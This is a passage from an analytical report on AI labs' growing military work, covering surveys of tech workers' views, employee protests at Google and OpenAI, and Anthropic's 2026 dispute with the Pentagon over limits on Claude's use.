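The argument that drone defense saves soldiers' lives did not satisfy all of OpenAI's staff. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here*, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees raised ethical concerns internally after the company announced its partnership with Anduril. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives", and the partnership went ahead. In 2018, by contrast, staff protests helped push Google out of Project Maven.

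Technology workers may have changed their minds about the military since then, leaving executives with little opposition to fear. Or they may have kept their views but lost the power to act on them, in which case their opposition could become effective again if they found a new source of power.

### What surveys show about workers' views

In a 2020 survey of people with AI skills at American companies, about 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project paid for by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the results in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They tested the impression, which the 2018 revolt had given many people, that AI workers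 as a group refused to work with the armed forces. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 responded.

Respondents' willingness depended heavily on the project. In an experiment, each respondent read about one contract that their employer was supposedly considering. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American combat troops. These groups had about 20 people each, so the percentages are rough, but willingness was significantly higher for humanitarian projects than for battlefield ones. Asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, 20 percent of all respondents said they would avoid the project, while 36 percent said they would express interest in joining it.

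Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to do defense work. Among those who already felt positive about it, 40 percent said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would, compared with only 9 percent of those who felt negative. If that pattern held later, the labs' talk about competition with China would have reassured staff who already supported defense work but persuaded few opponents.

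AI researchers objected more strongly to weapons than to other military uses, especially logistics. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey found that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to in response to such work. Threatening to resign in a survey is much easier than giving up a job, but labs would find these researchers the hardest to replace.

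A larger survey by the research institute RAND ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and drew 1,178 responses from three groups of software engineers: those in Silicon Valley, those at defense contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Executive Gov (2022) reports that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But more than three-quarters of each group considered China and Russia serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. Many engineers therefore accepted the need for armed forces before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began almost a year after the survey ended.

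The RAND and CSET surveys both had very low response rates. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* puts RAND's at 1.1 percent and CSET's at 1.4 percent, although the original Georgetown report gave 4 percent for the CSET survey. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Both surveys found that workers distinguish sharply between military uses of AI. In RAND's survey, 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised, while most accepted many other military applications.

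The newest survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), covers people about to enter the industry. Its respondents were 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among final-year students and recent graduates, the main group, 48 percent had no concern about their labor being used for military purposes, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Of six reasons for choosing a job, pay ranked first and ethics last.

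No one has asked the same kind of workers the same question before and after the labs changed their rules. Fewer than a quarter of Georgetown's respondents were negative in 2020 and 30 percent of the students were concerned in 2026, but the questions were different and two-thirds of the main student group were Canadian. The figures don't show that opposition collapsed. They also suggest that most AI workers had never opposed all military work, so executives did not need large numbers of them to change their minds before selling the armed forces an office assistant.

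Some people changed their minds, including engineers who told The New York Times that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had influenced them. But in the same article, which San Jose Inside reproduced, three engineers at Google and Meta described debates over whether advanced weapons would kill more people than traditional ones.

### What protests achieved

A determined minority can sometimes stop a project that most of their colleagues would tolerate. The roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were a small part of Google's workforce. Even in 2018, though, employee pressure did not work at every company. Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, that year. Microsoft employees asked their company to do the same, but it stayed in and won the contract in October 2019.

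By 2024, Google was treating protesters more harshly. That April it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government and military. The sit-ins were part of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon workers. In May, a small minority of staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging it to end its military contracts. Nine months later Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Vanessa Moran, a former employee, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the company's turn toward military work had made her "despondent".

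The largest protest across several labs came in February 2026, when the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signers, only about half of whom had given their names. Eventually, nearly 1,000 people from Google and about 100 from OpenAI signed. Both companies still agreed to put their models on classified military networks.

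Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI kept the military as a customer. Employees had objected and at least one senior employee had resigned, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed to the concession.

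Google's staff tried again in April with a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signers, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers. They asked Google to refuse all classified work because they would have no way of knowing how the military was using the models. Google signed its agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May.

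Several DeepMind employees then resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that research engineer Sofia Liguori had stepped down over current military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report of several other resignations from DeepMind. Google did not cancel its agreement.

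| Date | Protest | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google staff oppose Project Maven | About 4,000 signatures; at least a dozen resignations | Google gives up follow-on work and publishes its AI Principles |
| 2018 | Microsoft staff oppose the JEDI bid | Some employees | Microsoft keeps its bid and wins |
| April 2024 | Google staff hold sit-ins over work for Israel | Dozens of dismissals | Google keeps the contract |
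| May 2024 | DeepMind staff oppose military contracts | A small minority of staff | Google drops its weapons pledge nine months later |
| December 2024 | OpenAI staff question the Anduril deal | Internal objections; number not public | OpenAI keeps the partnership |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff support Anthropic's limits | Nearly 1,000 from Google, about 100 from OpenAI | Both companies sign classified agreements; OpenAI promises to renegotiate some terms |
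| April 2026 | Google staff oppose classified work | More than 560 signatures, later about 1,000; several resignations by October | Google signs and keeps its agreement |

The 2018 petition had about four times as many signatures as either 2026 letter, which could mean that fewer people objected or that more were afraid to sign. The large share of anonymous signers in February suggests that fear was at least part of the reason. But 2018 is the only time staff made a company give up a US military project, so the evidence that staff have lost power comes largely from a comparison with one success.

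### Why protest became harder

The most common explanation is the job market. Large technology companies began cutting staff in 2022, and engineers who doubt they can find another job have more to lose by protesting. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, was quoted in Fortune as saying that layoffs had weakened employees' leverage. She added that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. If the companies are right, a threat of mass resignation is somewhat less effective, because a company planning to cut jobs may not mind if people leave.

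Layoffs are a much more plausible explanation for the turn toward defense work at Google and Meta than at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast when they first changed their rules, and they did so before Google and Meta. A weak job market may have helped Google's managers resist their staff, but it can't have started the labs' turn toward defense work.

According to Laura Nolan, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for people in different teams to find one another. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 agreement because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. Employees who tried to stop that agreement couldn't see its terms, whereas in 2018 staff had learned of Maven before Google decided whether to continue the work.

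Changes in the technology have also made military work harder to refuse. In 2018 a specialist could decline to work on Maven, but an engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the Defense Department, without joining a military project. The DeepMind researcher described discovering that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Employees who don't want to contribute to military work might have to stop improving the product altogether.

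Resigning is also a weaker protest when most competitors have military customers. An engineer who left Google in 2018 could join OpenAI, which later banned military use. By the end of 2025, all five labs had military customers, so an objector who wanted to build the most advanced models had no obvious alternative employer. Several students in the 2026 survey similarly said that any large enough company would eventually do something they disliked.

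Pay in company shares can discourage protest. Employees usually receive the shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave. They also profit if the company's value rises, so a policy that might drive away a large customer could cost them money. At a lab whose valuation is multiplying, the shares may be worth far more than a salary. But people who have already sold a large holding can afford to resign, so share pay could either discourage or encourage protest among senior staff, who have the most influence.

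New hires may also be more willing to do defense work than the people they replace. Someone who joins Google in 2026 has had plenty of warning that it supplies the military, which employees who joined in 2015 did not expect. Aiken and colleagues found that people whose employers had held Defense Department contracts were more positive about such work, perhaps because objectors had avoided those employers or because employees had become more accepting as the work grew familiar.

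The student survey only partly supports the idea that objectors stay away. Abdalla and colleagues found that, among respondents who had applied to companies involved in something that concerned them, whether military work, pollution or invasions of privacy, only 55 percent said this would make them less likely to apply for jobs there. Many students evidently join companies whose work they still object to. They may keep quiet there because they underestimate how many people agree with them. Although 30 percent were concerned about military use of their labor, they guessed that only 17 percent of the field felt the same way.

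### Where staff still had power

A few AI researchers are extremely hard to replace, so the argument about layoffs, which depends on employees being replaceable, applies less to them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to use this in early 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he did not think Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He thought ten star researchers, or even one, might be enough, and chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

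Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures within two days on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would report to the chief scientist and advise on military contracts. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner says he never received their assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean joined more than 30 OpenAI and DeepMind employees in signing a court brief that supported Anthropic. Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave over Google's own agreement. Google signed the agreement in April, and Turner resigned.

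This is one disappointed campaigner's account, and he leaves out most of what people told him in private. Still, it suggests that scarce skills give researchers leverage only if someone is willing to quit. Those whose departure would do the most damage often have senior jobs that they value and other ways to influence the company. Google's star researchers don't seem to have tested whether the company could ignore them, so the episode doesn't show that it could.

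The protests also worried some defense officials. A New York Times article quoted by Turner reported that they were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. The court brief added to their concern that the company might withdraw again. Staff could therefore make a contract harder to win even when they couldn't persuade their managers. But the officials' reluctance also gave managers a reason to show that they would no longer give in to staff.

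In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Defense Department contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. No known petition forced the withdrawal. Managers may have expected one, or they may have disliked the project.

Microsoft provides the best evidence that workers can still change a military contract. In 2025 it limited an Israeli military unit's use of its services after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store large amounts of surveillance data about Palestinians. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) credit a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid with helping to force the change. But the two AI researchers favor such campaigns, and the press reports would have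 embarrassed Microsoft even without one. The company did not give up military customers in general. The case shows that staff can help restrict a particular use once outsiders have exposed it, which would be much harder on a classified American network.

DeepMind employees in London began organizing a union in 2025, partly over the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would legally have to respect the result. A union official accused management of treating talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith.

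Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December the staff were expecting to vote soon, and that the union would represent 1,200 workers. WIRED put the number at about 1,000. The organizers want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let armies automate killing. This right would protect individual objectors but not let them veto contracts. Refusing could still delay a project that needed their skills, but it would have less effect on the sale of a model they had already built.

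Workers in the United States have organized too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that groups representing employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft urged their companies in February 2026 to reject the Defense Department's terms. The groups also wanted more information about sales to immigration agencies. A campaign with several aims can recruit more people, but managers may find it harder to satisfy.

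### A cause or the removal of an obstacle

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff tried and failed to stop its first changes, as would be expected if the labs turned to defense because their staff had lost power. The company removed its military ban without an announcement, so most employees may have had no chance to object beforehand. Less than two months earlier, they had been powerful enough to reverse a decision by the board. After it dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. No comparable number used that power against military work.

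We can infer even less from the known protests about employees' views at Anthropic, Meta and xAI, because the main protests took place at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may have accepted its government work because the company kept limits on weapons and surveillance, or they may have objected privately. Employees who stayed publicly silent may have agreed with the work, been afraid to object, or not known about the contract.

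Of the four labs, Google best fits the explanation that employees had been holding back defense work. Its staff were the best organized, and it was the last to loosen its rules. It also changed its principles after the dismissals and the unsuccessful DeepMind letter. But Google was already a military supplier, so staff pressure had limited the kind of military work it did more than the amount. The staff's defeats in 2024 probably made it easier for managers to delete the list of banned uses, but managers had wanted more defense work long before then.

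## What Anthropic's 2026 break with the Pentagon shows

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Defense Department demand to drop two limits on how the military used Claude, and the company lost its place as a military supplier. At Google, by contrast, the objections to military work came from staff, and managers overrode them. The labs had stood to gain money, goodwill and access to officials from most of their earlier decisions, so it is hard to tell which of these they wanted. This time, Anthropic could keep all three only by dropping the limits.

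### The dispute and the replacement agreements

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

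Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. But the formal designation, dated 3 March, covered only defense work.

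OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks within hours of the talks failing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). Google and xAI also signed agreements in 2026. By September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

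### What each side argued

The department argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses AI, within the law. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over the military's lawful uses of it.

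Michael also gave practical reasons. He said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits only if the department called the company for permission in real time. If so, a commander might have had to call a private company in an emergency. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the company would keep its software running. Press reports identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

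Anthropic's case for the limits was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI made possible. The company also showed in court that it could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

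Two courts then disagreed about why the government had punished the company. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the dispute reached the press. Even on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

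In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader law. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech. They also thought the risk was real even if Anthropic could not change an installed model, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic shaped how each one behaved. They did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it.

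The courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive even though they had emails, sworn statements and a memorandum explaining the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has comparable records of those companies' 2024 decisions.

### Revenue and the decision to refuse

Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, along with any larger contracts that might have followed. It hardly needed the money. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these announcements, put its run-rate revenue at $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion by early April. When it raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic (2026) said its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion in May. One year of the lost agreement, at most $100 million, equals about 0.3 percent of the increase in run-rate revenue between February and May.

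These figures don't show what a complete ban would have cost. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the president's order and the designation challenged in her court, so civilian agencies and most private customers had less to fear. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, and the company remained shut out of Defense Department contracts.

Amodei also could not have known in February how fast sales would grow that spring, but he knew that commercial sales were already rising quickly from a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that direct defense sales were a small part of the total. More importantly, Hegseth had told him the penalty in advance. A company that cared mainly about revenue would probably have accepted the department's terms, because refusing put many private contracts at risk as well as the military one.

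Anthropic still wanted to work for the armed forces. By January its terms for the department's suppliers already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said it had supported American troops since June 2024 and had "every intention of continuing to do so". In April it gave government partners access to Mythos, then its most powerful model, and paid for work to secure critical software without charging national security customers.

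Because the work was free, money from those customers can't have been the immediate reason for it. Amodei may have wanted to help defend a democracy, as he had argued since 2024, or to keep some influence over how officials used AI. He may equally have hoped that a useful new model would persuade the government to lift the ban. Later that month he discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

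A company that took defense work mainly to secure a good position before the state took control of AI would probably have given in, especially when Hegseth was threatening to compel it anyway. Anthropic's refusal fits better with Amodei's stated aim of strengthening democracies, if he thought these two uses would weaken them. He might also have thought that the purpose of having influence was to have a say over such uses.

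### The cost of angering the government

Anthropic stood to lose much more in private business than the contract was worth. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. Its finance chief estimated that the actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least 20 times the most the lost agreement could have paid per year on average. Trade associations told the court that their members, who sell to the government, had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

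Most of this damage may never have happened, but executives at other labs had to make their decisions before they could know that. In her dissent from the appeals ruling, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Fear of punishment is therefore a credible reason, from March 2026 onward, for a lab to stay in defense work on the government's terms.

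How much a lab risks by refusing the Pentagon's terms depends on which court was right. If Judge Lin was right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. On the appeals court's reading, refusing an essential term, even quietly, was enough to bring further penalties.

Some of the trouble that followed probably had causes other than the break with the Pentagon. After the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models in June, Hegseth boasted that his own department had removed the company "forever". But *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that the order came about because researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had got one of the models to reveal software vulnerabilities and had told the White House.

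The administration was not united against Anthropic. In September, a senior defense official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A lab that angers one department may still be able to work with others.

### Rivals who were ready to sign

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had alternatives. At the February meeting he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. OpenAI's agreement a few days later supported his claim about other suppliers. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

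This looks like competition rather than imitation. Anthropic, the most prominent lab on classified networks, had just refused the department's terms, and its rivals accepted them and took over its work. Staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter asking their leaders to follow Anthropic's example, without success. Labs evidently have good reason to fear losing military business to a rival, at least when the rival's model is good enough.

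Labs had competed much less for this work before. Michael said the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and Anthropic described itself as the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks. If Anthropic had the classified market largely to itself until 2026, fear of losing that business to a rival can't explain much about why it entered, though it might explain why the other labs wanted to catch up.

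OpenAI said that technical and contractual safeguards under its agreement would in practice produce the same restrictions Anthropic had wanted. If that is true, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which supports Judge Lin's view that Anthropic's real offense was public criticism. Otherwise, OpenAI gave up more than it admitted. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he later apologized and said he had written the memo within hours of the talks collapsing.

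The speed of the replacement also bears on the 2025 argument by Google's Demis Hassabis that refusing military work achieves little once many companies have good models. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, but the department still had access to a frontier model. However, moving the classified work took the department more than six months, so the refusal did place some burden on the military.

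### How customers reacted

Defense work can also drive customers away. When OpenAI announced its agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day, and downloads of Claude rose 51 percent over the same weekend. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* gives these estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's paid consumer subscriptions more than doubled in the early months of 2026.

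The percentages may exaggerate the reaction. Few people uninstall a popular app on an ordinary day, so even a fourfold rise could be small compared with ChatGPT's total users, and some of those who left may have come back. Quartz attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to businesses rather than consumers. The number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled between February and April, to over 1,000. Many of them probably wanted a good coding tool and had no strong opinion about the Defense Department.

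Still, the reaction gives Anthropic a possible commercial motive for refusing. Credit card data show a sharp rise in new subscribers in the weeks before Amodei's statement of 26 February, while the press was already covering the dispute. Anthropic could have noticed before giving its final answer that the publicity was attracting customers. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. But refusing for this reason would have been a huge gamble, because the new subscriptions would have had to offset the possible loss of billions of dollars from larger customers.

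The reaction also suggests one reason OpenAI removed its military ban so quietly in January 2024. A company that sells to the public has more to lose than to gain by advertising military work.

### From 2026 back to 2024

A contract that Anthropic could easily give up in 2026 would have transformed its finances when it first opened its models to government agencies, because the company was much smaller then. Amodei's refusal is good evidence that revenue did not control his decisions by 2026, but it doesn't rule out that revenue was one reason the company entered defense work.

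Refusing further military uses is also a separate decision from starting military work. An executive might start for the money and later find two uses intolerable, or might both start the work and refuse those uses out of conviction.

The dispute is even weaker evidence of the other labs' original motives. OpenAI, Google and xAI could have signed in 2026 for revenue, political goodwill or patriotism, or because they saw nothing wrong with the terms. Meta took no visible part in the dispute.

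Anthropic's two limits predate its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Its public policy of September 2023 already banned weapons work and covertly tracking people, and its terms for the Defense Department had always excluded autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. During those years the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract. Anthropic's leaders were therefore probably sincere about the limits when they first sold to the military, whatever other reasons they had for the work.
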